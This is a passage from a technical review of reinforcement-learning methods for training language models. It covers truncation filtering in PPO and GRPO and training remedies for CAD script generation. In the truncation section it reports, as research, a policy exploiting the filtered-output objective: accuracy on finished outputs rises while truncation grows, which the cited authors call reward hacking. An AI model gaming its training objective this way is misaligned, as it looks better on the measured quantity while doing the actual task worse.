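Filtered training moves the policy down this table. The quantity it optimises doubles, while overall accuracy falls by 16 percentage points.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the length limit in actual use. If users will allow much longer outputs, and most of the truncated answers would eventually have finished, the long approach may be better. The 80% is probably too optimistic, though, because answers that finish within the limit tend to be for easier problems. If the truncated answers were stuck in loops, a higher limit wouldn't help.

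### Runs in which the policy stopped finishing

Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO on 200 programming problems whose solutions earn graded scores. Outputs were limited to 32,768 tokens. In PPO, the actor is the policy and the critic is the network that predicts the baseline. Three runs differed only in how they treated truncated outputs.

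With truncated outputs filtered from the training of both the actor and the critic, the reward of finished outputs rose, but the share of truncated outputs approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only from the actor's training gave the best overall reward, although truncation spiked and the reward dropped around step 160. On mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering for both networks again led to more truncation and lower scores.

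Filtering only the actor helps because the critic still learns from truncated outputs. Its baseline is then the average reward of all outputs, R_all, which is lower than R_fin. The average update becomes

∇R_fin + (R_fin − R_all) ∇log P_fin

The second term rewards finishing. But if truncated outputs score zero, R_all equals P_fin × R_fin, so the factor in brackets is (1 − P_fin) × R_fin. In the gradient of the true objective J, divided by P_fin, that factor is R_fin. Filtering only the actor therefore restores just 70% of the incentive to finish when 70% of outputs are truncated, and 5% when 5% are.

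In the example with short and long answers, this isn't enough. The next table gives the average advantage of each approach when the policy chooses them equally often. Filtered outputs count as zero, and the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation.

| Treatment | Baseline | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated outputs score zero | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Filtering, finished-only baseline | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
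| Filtering, whole-group baseline | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

With the whole-group baseline, which the critic learns when the system filters only the actor, both approaches get a positive advantage. The long approach gets a larger one, so it still becomes more common, though the incentive is weaker than with the finished-only baseline.

Zhou and colleagues' own results also show that filtering the actor isn't a complete solution. Two of three such runs on the programming problems collapsed, and so did the run on mathematics. They blame the critic, which learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. The average squared size of its gradient on a prompt is proportional to

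(prediction error)² + variance of the prompt's rewards

As the critic's predictions improve, variance in the rewards starts to account for most of its remaining error, so the prompts with the most erratic rewards influence the critic most. Keeping truncated outputs in the critic's data can make this worse.

The full EasyPPO method therefore divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts and limits the gradient of each part separately, so one extreme reward distorts the learning from fewer rollouts. None of its three runs on the programming problems collapsed. The table shows the best test score each method reached, including on a task where the model searches for information over several turns.

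| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the actor | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Filtering the actor alone helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. Best scores do not reflect later collapses, so the evidence that EasyPPO makes training more stable is stronger than the evidence that it raises the best score. Its 1.5-point lead over ordinary PPO on AIME 2024 is within the test's noise.

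The same problem appears in GRPO. With their 8K limit, He and colleagues compared no filtering with filtering under the finished-only and whole-group baselines. With the finished-only baseline, finished outputs became more accurate, but truncation increased and overall training accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking. Results with the whole-group baseline fell between those with the finished-only baseline and those without filtering, as the derivation predicts.

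Without filtering, the policy first learned to write shorter outputs. Over roughly the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because fewer outputs hit the limit, but the accuracy of finished outputs fell sharply. This drop is a drawback of the fixed penalty, but it was temporary. When He and colleagues tested the models on AIME 2024 with a 32K-token limit, all three versions were equally accurate, and the one trained without filtering used fewer tokens. In later training with a higher limit, its outputs grew longer again and its accuracy improved.

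### Why the trials disagree

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most systematic comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, raising the length limit each time. In every stage, runs with and without filtering started from the same model. The next table shows their results alongside those of the other trials.

| Training run | Limit | Truncated at the start | Effect of filtering |
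|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 32B, mathematics | 16K to 20K | Not reported | AIME 2024 score rose from 30% to 36% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B, mathematics | 8K | About 40% | No gain when tested at 32K |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, 7B, mathematics | 8K | About 30% | Clear gain |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, next stage | 16K | Not reported | Smaller gain |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, next stage | 24K | Not reported | Almost none |
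| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, last stage | 32K | Not reported | Lower scores |
| EasyPPO's test of filtering both networks, 9B, programming | 32K | Not reported | Truncation approached 100% |
| EasyPPO's test of filtering both networks, 9B, mathematics | 8K | Not reported | More truncation, lower scores |

Which outputs the limit cuts off would explain much of the pattern. A short limit cuts off many sound solutions, so filtering removes many unfair penalties. With a long limit, sound solutions have usually finished, and a larger share of the truncated outputs are loops. Filtering then removes fair penalties, and nothing discourages the loops. Experiments with Qwen3-8B models fit this explanation. Filtering helped substantially at 8K but much less at 20K, where more of the truncated outputs were repeating themselves or failing to stop.

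Liu and colleagues attribute their gain at 8K to the large share of truncated outputs, but He and colleagues had an even larger share and saw no benefit. Both teams used 7-billion-parameter models built on the same base model. The choice of baseline and the training problems may each explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues used fairly easy problems in this stage, most of which the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A truncated attempt at such a problem may be a correct solution with too much checking, which filtering keeps from being penalized.

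The results from the 32K stage also bear on whether filtering prepares a model for longer outputs. Liu and colleagues tested both versions of the model with output limits of 32K and 64K tokens, on mathematics and on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

| Test limit | Last training stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | With filtering | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
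| 32K | Without filtering | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| 64K | With filtering | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| 64K | Without filtering | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The version trained without filtering scored higher in all eight comparisons, even when both versions were tested at twice the training length limit. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the conclusion from DeepCoder that filtering helps a model use longer outputs. The differences on AIME are about the size of the test noise, but the three-point difference on LiveCodeBench v6 is harder to dismiss as noise. The model trained without filtering also wrote more concisely. However, all three of its earlier training stages had used filtering, so the comparison supports turning filtering off late in training but can't show that it was unnecessary earlier.

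A short limit can be useful even when it lowers scores at first. In Liu and colleagues' training, the 8K stage reduced the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6, but the 16K stage then raised it to 56.7. When they skipped the 8K stage, the score levelled off at 51.8. They suggest the tight limit taught the model to reason more concisely, which left it more room for hard problems later. In experiments by He and colleagues, starting at 8K instead of 16K brought no such gain in accuracy but saved about 100 hours over 1,000 steps.

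Some problems with long outputs may have little to do with truncation. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *VL Norm* that the gradient from one output gets noisier roughly in proportion to its length, whether or not the output finishes. They give longer outputs less weight within each group and report better results than with DAPO's filter or its soft penalty. Their tests used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with limits of 3,072 and 8,192 tokens, so the results don't cover the long limits at which filtering did the most harm.

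To check whether the zeros are unfair, a developer can let a sample of truncated outputs continue to several times the limit and then score them. If many turn out to be correct, filtering or a higher limit is worth trying. If nearly all are still looping, the penalty is working as intended. A developer could also penalise only outputs that repeat themselves and filter the rest, since repetition is easy to detect, but none of the trials in the table tested this.

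### CAD scripts and agents

CAD scripts are usually short, so truncation is more likely to be caused by a loop. GACO-CAD's scripts averaged under 100 tokens, so a script that reaches a limit of several thousand has almost certainly gone wrong. *CADENA* reports that about a sixth of one CAD system's failures were programs cut off in repetition loops. Giving truncated outputs a reward of zero seems right for a policy that writes only the script. Filtering them out would remove the penalty for a common failure.

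CAD-RL is a less clear case because its policy writes a plan before the script, and a long plan can be sound. But its filter didn't cause the failure that Zhou and colleagues saw. Nearly all the scripts it wrote after training executed, so very few test outputs can have been cut off before the script was complete. When truncation is that rare, how it is handled makes little difference.

CAD also has a complication that mathematics lacks, because a CadQuery script cut off between two operations can still run and build part of the solid, provided the system manages to extract the unfinished code. That partial solid might have the right plate but none of the holes, and still earn a high IoU. Filtering would discard that score, and a fixed penalty would override it. Scoring the partial solid would keep the information but would also reward the policy for leaving the last features unbuilt.

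The same choice arises when an agent runs out of steps or time. If the agent will have the same budget when deployed, running out is a real failure, and Pardo and colleagues suggest telling the agent how much of the budget remains. This markedly improved PPO's performance and stability in their tests on 19 simulated control tasks. A language model can in principle judge how much it has written, but it can learn the limit only if the limit stays fixed or appears in the prompt. Training in stages changes the limit, so behavior learned with an 8K limit may be wrong with a 16K limit.

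The search task in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which limited each response to 4,096 tokens, is a small test of this kind. Filtering only the actor raised the peak score from 39.5% to 41.7% compared with no filtering. Both runs later fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets, but EasyPPO, which filters the actor in the same way, did not. On this task, stabilising the critic mattered far more than whether truncated outputs reached the actor.

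## Which training methods stabilise learning under sparse feedback?

Partial credit makes feedback less sparse by changing the reward. Most other remedies keep the reward unchanged and instead change which rollouts the policy learns from or how each rollout updates the weights. CAD projects usually adopt several remedies at once, so it's often hard to tell which helped.

### A supervised start

The most reliable remedy is a cold start, which gives reinforcement learning an initial policy that already succeeds some of the time. Before any training, 98.83% of the scripts from CAD-Coder's base model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, were invalid. At that rate, every script fails in 91% of groups of eight. After supervised training on 8,000 examples, only 5.33% were invalid, so almost every group would contain working scripts to compare.

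Guan and colleagues then added a short second stage of 1,500 examples that include a written plan. The plan divides the part into components, places their coordinate systems, and lists the sketches and extrusions. The table shows what each stage contributed, with Chamfer distances in thousandths.

| Training | Mean distance | Median distance | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 74.55 | 0.33 | 5.33% |
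| Full recipe without the supervised stage | 76.20 | 0.95 | 5.33% |
| Supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 17.34 | 0.20 | 4.95% |
| Full recipe, with planning examples | 6.54 | 0.17 | 1.45% |

The second row may not be a clean test of reinforcement learning from scratch. Guan and colleagues label it their full method without supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the policy still trained on the 1,500 planning examples. The low invalid rate is consistent with this, since a policy that began by producing 98.83% invalid scripts would have had very little to learn from.

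The planning examples brought a large gain for so little data, but some of that gain may come from extra practice on hard shapes. Guan and colleagues built the examples from the shapes their data pipeline had reproduced worst, and corrected the scripts by hand. Training on the same 1,500 scripts without the plans would test this explanation.

In CAD-RL's cleaner ablation, Niu and colleagues compared cold starts with and without written reasoning, before any reinforcement learning. Including reasoning raised IoU from 50.1% to 63.9% on everyday descriptions and from 51.7% to 64.5% on structured ones. The reinforcement-learning stage then added 8.4 and 14.2 points respectively, so the reasoning examples improved IoU by about as much as reinforcement learning did.

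The quality of the examples also seems to matter more than their number. When Guan and colleagues replaced the 8,000 best scripts with 70,000 of medium quality, the finished system's mean distance rose from 6.54 to 9.89 and its invalid rate from 1.45% to 3.21%.

ReCAD also needed both supervised training and reinforcement learning. In the ablation by Li and colleagues, the mean distance was 155.67 with supervised training alone, 179.50 with reinforcement learning alone, and 72.47 with the full method. The full method also includes two techniques described below, but removing either one raised the distance only to 87.34 or 90.83.

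A cold start also has to suit the task. Before training on the Fusion 360 collection, Joglekar and colleagues had two supervised models to choose from, one that produced valid scripts for 96% of the test drawings and one that did so for 65%. They chose the first because they considered valid code very important for fast and stable training. The choice was sensible, but sparsity alone doesn't justify it, because even at a 65% success rate, all eight scripts in a group would fail only about 0.02% of the time if failures were independent. The first model also produced more accurate shapes, with a mean IoU of 0.37 against 0.17, which was probably a bigger advantage.

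### Practice on the policy's own mistakes

Supervised training shows a model only correct scripts, so the model gets no practice at avoiding its own errors. Online reinforcement learning provides that practice by sampling each group of scripts from the latest version of the policy. According to *CADENA*, cadrille was the first system to use online reinforcement learning to recover CAD programs from existing shapes.

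The main benefit of online training seems to be fewer invalid outputs. On MCB, the collection of real mechanical parts, 21.5% of outputs from the earlier supervised system CAD-Recode were invalid, compared with 1.5% for cadrille. CAD-Recode has the higher average IoU on valid outputs, 71.1% against 66.2%, but counting invalid outputs as zero changes the figures to roughly 56% and 65%. The ranking reverses in the same way on DeepCAD and Fusion 360. However, this is weak evidence for online training because CAD-Recode worked from point clouds and cadrille from images.

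The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded construction steps. SOV-CAD, an offline system, reports an invalid rate of 7.3% on DeepCAD, while *CADENA*'s online policy has a rate of 0.3%. Again, the systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause; for example, CADENA's model is about thirty times as large.

### Dropping groups with no reward differences

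A group in which every rollout earns the same reward adds nothing to the gradient but still takes up space in the batch. If rewards differ within only 200 of 512 groups, the average gradient is smaller and noisier. To prevent this, *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups that each contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that DAPO's developers added in turn to plain GRPO. It brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, far more than the test noise of about 1.7 points. The extra sampling barely affected total training time, partly because a few very long outputs already determined how long each round took and partly because the run needed fewer steps. The main limitation is that the experiment covered only mathematics and added dynamic sampling on top of the other four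 changes, so the gain might differ without them.

Dynamic sampling can't create successes, and the number of prompts it must sample grows quickly as successes become rarer. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 10% on every prompt, filling a batch of 512 takes about 630 prompts. At 1% it takes about 3,400, and at 0.1% about 32,000, which is more than half a million rollouts. A policy that weak needs a better cold start or partial credit first.

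Two CAD solids seldom have exactly the same IoU, so the filter needs a threshold. *CADENA* drops groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001. Such a low threshold makes sense because CADENA computes IoU directly from the meshes. If a system estimates IoU from random points, as ConCAD does, the estimates for four equally good parts could easily have a standard deviation of 0.005, fifty times the threshold. The filter would then keep the group, and the policy would learn from noise.

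### Scoring one operation at a time

*CADENA* combines this filter with a different way of sampling. Its policy sees the target shape and the part built so far, and writes one operation, such as an extrusion or a hole. A training round works like this:

1. The system takes 16 target shapes. The policy builds each one by always choosing its most probable output, for up to 10 operations.
2. The system returns to every partial build along the way and samples 32 candidates for the next operation.
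3. It runs each candidate and computes the IoU between the resulting solid and the target. A candidate that fails to run scores zero.
4. It drops the group if no candidate improves on the partial build, or if the rewards barely vary.
5. It computes GRPO advantages for the remaining groups and keeps the two candidates with the largest advantages in either direction.
6. It sorts the groups by how much their rewards vary and fills batches of 48 candidates, dropping any left over at the low end.

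A round usually yields three to five updates, which corresponds to roughly 70 to 120 surviving groups, since each supplies two candidates. The system runs 32 candidates to learn from two, which is practical only because each candidate is a single operation.

Scoring single operations makes feedback much less sparse. If a policy gets each operation to run 80% of the time, a ten-operation script written in one go runs only 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). But when the system branches by one operation from a partial build that already works, 80% of the candidates run. The score also shows which operation helped, while a score for the whole script gives every line the same credit.

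The drawback is that the reward accounts for only the next step. For example, a part might consist of a plate with a volume of 1,000 and a thin tube on top with a volume of 50. The plate alone has an IoU of 0.95 with the finished part. One way to make the tube is to add a solid cylinder with a volume of 250 and then drill it out. Adding the cylinder lowers the IoU to 0.84, so the policy learns to avoid this step even though drilling would then complete the part. In this case, the policy can instead sketch a ring and extrude the tube directly. A part that can't be made without temporarily lowering the IoU would be harder to learn.

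Keeping the two advantages with the largest absolute values is meant to give the update both good and bad examples, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a partial build has an IoU of 0.60, and 29 of the 32 candidates leave it there. One raises it to 0.70 and two crash. The crashes have advantages of −3.85 and the improvement has +0.91, so the system keeps both crashes and discards the only useful operation. Keeping the best and the worst candidate would avoid this.

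On the full MCB test set, reinforcement learning raised IoU from 75.2% to 88.2% and cut the invalid rate from 12.0% to 0.7%. The supervised model reached only 82.8% IoU even when it tried 12 candidates for every operation and kept the best. But no experiment removes the method's filter, branching or choice of two candidates, so their separate contributions are unknown.

### Extra help on hard prompts

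Filtering drops the prompts that a policy can't solve, which may be the ones it most needs to learn. ReCAD instead shows the policy reference code for hard prompts. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each prompt and marked the prompt as hard if the best reward was below 0.8. For hard prompts, the policy sees the reference code while it writes some of the rollouts in each group, and it writes the others without help. All the rollouts in a group share one baseline.

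The update then trains the policy to write the guided answers without the reference code. It does this through the probability ratio, which divides the current policy's probability for each token without the code by the sampling policy's probability with it. If the policy would write a certain dimension 90% of the time with the code and 5% of the time without it, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.9, or 0.056.

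If the rollout scored well, the token's gradient has only 5.6% of its usual strength. If the rollout scored badly, an ordinary lower clipping limit of 0.8 removes the gradient. Successful guided rollouts therefore push the policy gently towards tokens it would rarely have chosen, while failed ones have little effect on those tokens. This seems a reasonable way to learn from guidance, since a large update towards very unlikely tokens could destabilise the policy.

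This is one of the few methods that a CAD project has tested separately. Removing the guidance raised both the mean and the median Chamfer distance, the median from 34.31 to 42.85 thousandths. The invalid rate hardly changed, at 0.81% with guidance and 0.93% without. Guidance therefore seems to have helped more by improving the shapes than by preventing crashes. The method needs reference code, though, so it can't help with collections that contain only finished shapes.

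Li and colleagues also tested a curriculum, which moves the policy from easy tasks to harder ones. The policy learned to draw closed loops, then faces and complete sketches, then single extrusions, and finally parts made from several extrusions. Within each level, shapes with fewer curves came first. Without this order, the mean distance was 90.83 and the invalid rate tripled to 2.42%. CAD may suit a curriculum particularly well because complex parts contain the simpler shapes. In the Manufactoria puzzles described earlier, by contrast, one set of easier puzzles led to success, but another of similar difficulty didn't help at all.

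A policy can also retry after a failure. *CADENA* describes IterCAD, an agent that generates and edits CAD models over several turns while running its code in a sandbox. Repair can make feedback much less sparse. Suppose 90% of first attempts crash and each round of repair fixes 30% of the remaining failures. After five rounds, only 15% of scripts still crash, and the chance that all eight scripts in a group crash falls from 43% to almost zero.

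The best evidence for repair comes from models that received no CAD training. Joglekar and colleagues let GPT-5.5 correct a failed script up to five times, then compare drawings of its part with the original drawing and revise the script twice. Across the four test sets, the share of valid scripts rose from 88–96% to 100%, and mean IoU rose by 7 to 14 points. On the set with the 14-point gain, 12% of the first scripts had failed and counted as zero. If the repaired scripts were as good as the others, they would account for about 8 of those points, and the comparison of drawings would account for the rest.

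These results show that repair improves the final output, but not that training with repair produces a better policy. Rewarding only the final script can give a poor first draft the same credit as the repair that fixed it. A useful experiment would train one policy with repairs and another without, using the same number of program runs, and test both with a single attempt per task.

### Wider clipping limits

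Clipping limits control how much the policy can learn from its rollouts before it has to sample again, whereas the methods so far change which rollouts it learns from. Niu and colleagues worried that the usual limits on the ratio, 0.8 and 1.2, would make CAD-RL's policy settle too early on one way of building each part, so that the scripts in a group became nearly identical. They loosened the limits, giving 0.6 and 1.8 as examples.

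Take a token with a positive advantage A whose probability has risen by half since the system sampled it, so that its ratio is 1.5. With an upper limit of 1.2, its term in the objective is

min( 1.5A, 1.2A ) = 1.2A

This is constant, so its gradient is zero and the token stops learning. With a limit of 1.8, the term is

min( 1.5A, 1.5A ) = 1.5A

This still grows with the token's probability, so learning continues until the ratio reaches 1.8.

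The difference matters most for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can rise to almost 100% under either limit, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% or 1.8%. If every batch pushed such a token to its limit, a limit of 1.2 would take 22 batches to raise it from 1% to 50%, and a limit of 1.8 would take 7. When successes are rare, the tokens that lead to them are often unlikely, so a tight limit could slow learning considerably.

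*DAPO* makes the same argument but raises only the upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, which would shorten the climb to 16 batches. Tokens that reached the old limit had an average probability below 20%, which fits the argument. The higher limit also stopped the collapse of the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. A policy with very low entropy writes almost the same answer every time. DAPO added its changes in sequence, and this one raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. Two points could easily be noise, so the evidence that the higher limit preserves variety is better than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

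DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. CAD-RL uses a looser limit of 0.6. If ten batches in a row each push a token with 1% probability down to the limit, its probability falls to 0.11% with a limit of 0.8 and to 0.006% with a limit of 0.6. The policy would then almost never sample the token, even if it were needed elsewhere.

CAD-RL's ablation adds the whole reinforcement-learning stage at once, so there is no separate evidence for its limits. Niu and colleagues don't say how many updates they made from each batch, and the limits would have no effect if there was only one. DAPO's system made 16 updates per batch, so its limits could affect training.

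Several newer papers argue that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. Doubling a probability from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of 2 but changes the probability by only one percentage point. Cutting a probability from 90% to 72% gives a ratio of 0.8 but changes it by 18 points. Fixed limits on the ratio would stop the first change early and allow all of the second, although the second alters the policy's behaviour much more.

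*BandPO* sets limits that depend on how likely each token already is. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the probability ratio with an estimate of how far the policy's probabilities have moved overall. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2026) call clipping a crude approximation that often causes unstable updates, and instead limit the KL divergence at each token.

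Limits on individual tokens may still be too weak for long outputs. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that the classical bound on the error from learning with out-of-date samples grows with the square of the output's length. The bound for an output of 10,000 tokens is 10,000 times as large as for one of 100 tokens, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The paper derives bounds that grow more slowly. The problem matters less for a CAD policy that writes only a short script than for one that reasons at length first.

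### Giving more weight to numbers

One wrong digit can ruin a part, but a dimension is only a few tokens in a script. Niu and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to tokens for numbers and for operations that affect the geometry. Their loss for one script is

(1 / Z) Σₜ ωₜ ℓ(sₜ), with Z = Σₜ ωₜ

where ℓ(sₜ) is the loss on token sₜ and ωₜ is its weight. The weight is 1 for ordinary tokens and larger for the important ones. If 6 tokens in a 30-token script are numbers and each has a weight of 2, their share of the loss rises from 20% to 33%. The share of the other tokens falls, because dividing by Z keeps the total the same.

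Niu and colleagues' formula omits the advantage. They define ℓ as the negative log-likelihood, the loss from supervised training, so minimising the formula as written would make every sampled script more likely, including those that crash. They presumably multiply each token's loss by the script's advantage, as GRPO does, but they don't say so. They also don't give the size of the larger weights or explain exactly how the system identifies the tokens that receive them.

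Even with the advantage included, the weights don't identify which dimension is wrong. If a script has five correct dimensions and one wrong one, and scores below average, training makes all six less likely. The extra weight makes the probability of the correct dimensions fall further too. This effect should average out over many samples, but it could make the updates noisier.

CAD-RL's ablation doesn't test the weights separately. Niu and colleagues say the finished system's results support the idea, since 98.83% of its scripts generated from structured prompts ran but IoU was only 78.7%. These results show that dimensions are still a problem, which is a reason to try such weights, but not that the weights helped.

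### Length, deviation and whole-script ratios

Plain GRPO averages the loss over each output's tokens before averaging over the group, so every output has the same total weight regardless of length. If a good 100-token script has an advantage of +1 and a crashed script that repeats itself for 2,000 tokens has −1, each token in the good script gets a weight of 0.01, while each token in the repetitive one gets −0.0005. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty on each token of a failed script by making the script longer.

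A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this effect by dividing every output by the same constant. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Joglekar and colleagues adopted both changes for Ortho2CAD, using the maximum output length, 7,680 tokens, as the constant. In the example, every token now has the same weight, so the repetitive script affects the update 20 times as much as the good one. This penalises repetition properly but gives long outputs more influence, which can add noise.

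With sparse feedback, it's less clear that removing the division by the standard deviation helps. The division gives rare successes more weight, but it also magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal parts. *CADENA* keeps the division and drops groups whose rewards barely vary, to avoid magnifying those differences.

Joglekar and colleagues don't compare their version of GRPO with the plain one, so Ortho2CAD's improvement doesn't show whether either change helped. The closest evidence is from *DAPO*, which also gave every token in a group equal weight. This raised the AIME 2024 score by one point, well within the noise. *DAPO* kept the change mainly because training was more stable and output length grew more steadily.

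Another variant, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), changes the ratio. It clips a whole output at once, using the geometric mean of its token ratios:

ρ = ( π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the output. The argument is that the reward belongs to the whole output, so the limit should too. Suppose one dimension in a 100-token script has a ratio of 1.5 and all the other tokens have a ratio of 1. Ordinary clipping at 1.2 stops that dimension from learning and leaves the other tokens alone. The geometric mean is only 1.004, so GSPO with the same limit would let the whole script continue. GSPO therefore needs much tighter limits, and once a script reaches them, all its tokens stop learning together.

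Li and colleagues trained FutureCAD with GSPO. FutureCAD's scripts can refer to an edge or face in plain words, and a second model finds it on the solid. The system improved after reinforcement learning, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GSPO.

Joglekar and colleagues also cite GSPO's reasoning, but it does not affect clipping in Ortho2CAD, which makes only one update from each group and so always has a ratio of 1. At that ratio, the gradient for a whole script is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Making only one update is a simple way to keep training stable, because the policy never learns from out-of-date samples. However, it requires more sampling, since the system uses each script only once.

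### The KL penalty

The KL penalty limits the policy's drift, which could protect its ability to write valid code while rewards are rare. *CADENA* is the only one of these CAD projects to test the penalty separately. It compares two runs that use the same IoU reward and differ only in the penalty. The table shows mean IoU in percent, first on samples of 1,000 parts and then on the full test sets.

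| Test parts | Sample, no penalty | Sample, penalty | Full set, no penalty | Full set, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Fusion 360 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| MCB | 91.4 | 93.4 | 88.3 | 88.2 |

On the samples, the penalty seemed to help everywhere and reduced the invalid rate on all three collections. On the full sets, IoU differed by at most 0.2 points, with neither setting consistently better, and the invalid rate on DeepCAD and MCB was higher with the penalty. CADENA's final system therefore leaves the penalty out, which also avoids running a second model during training.

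CADENA started from a supervised model that already built most parts well, and its reward was difficult to exploit, so the penalty might still help when the starting policy is weaker or more fragile, or when the reward comes from a judge. DAPO's developers left the penalty out because a policy learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

### How well each method has been tested

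The ratings below refer to evidence that the method itself helped, rather than the training recipe that included it.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised cold start | Nearly every rollout fails | Strong: large gains in CAD-Coder and ReCAD |
| Reasoning examples | Poor planning of complex parts | Moderate: clear gains in CAD-Coder and CAD-RL |
| Dynamic sampling | Groups with equal rewards | Moderate: 8 points in *DAPO*, on mathematics only |
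| Branching and filtering | Whole scripts seldom succeed | Weak: *CADENA* improved, but no separate test |
| Reference code as guidance | Prompts the policy can't solve | Moderate: one separate test in ReCAD |
| Curriculum | Complex parts come too early | Moderate: one separate test in ReCAD |
| Repair over several turns | Crashes on the first attempt | Good for final outputs, unclear for training |
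| Wider clipping | Unlikely tokens learn slowly | Weak: 2 points in *DAPO*, no separate test in CAD-RL |
| Extra weight on numbers | Inaccurate dimensions | None: no separate test in CAD-RL |
| Dr. GRPO | Bias from length and reward spread | Weak: no comparison with plain GRPO in Ortho2CAD |
| GSPO | Clipping individual tokens | Weak: FutureCAD's gains don't isolate it |
| KL penalty | Drift from the starting policy | Tested separately in *CADENA*, with no gain on the full sets |
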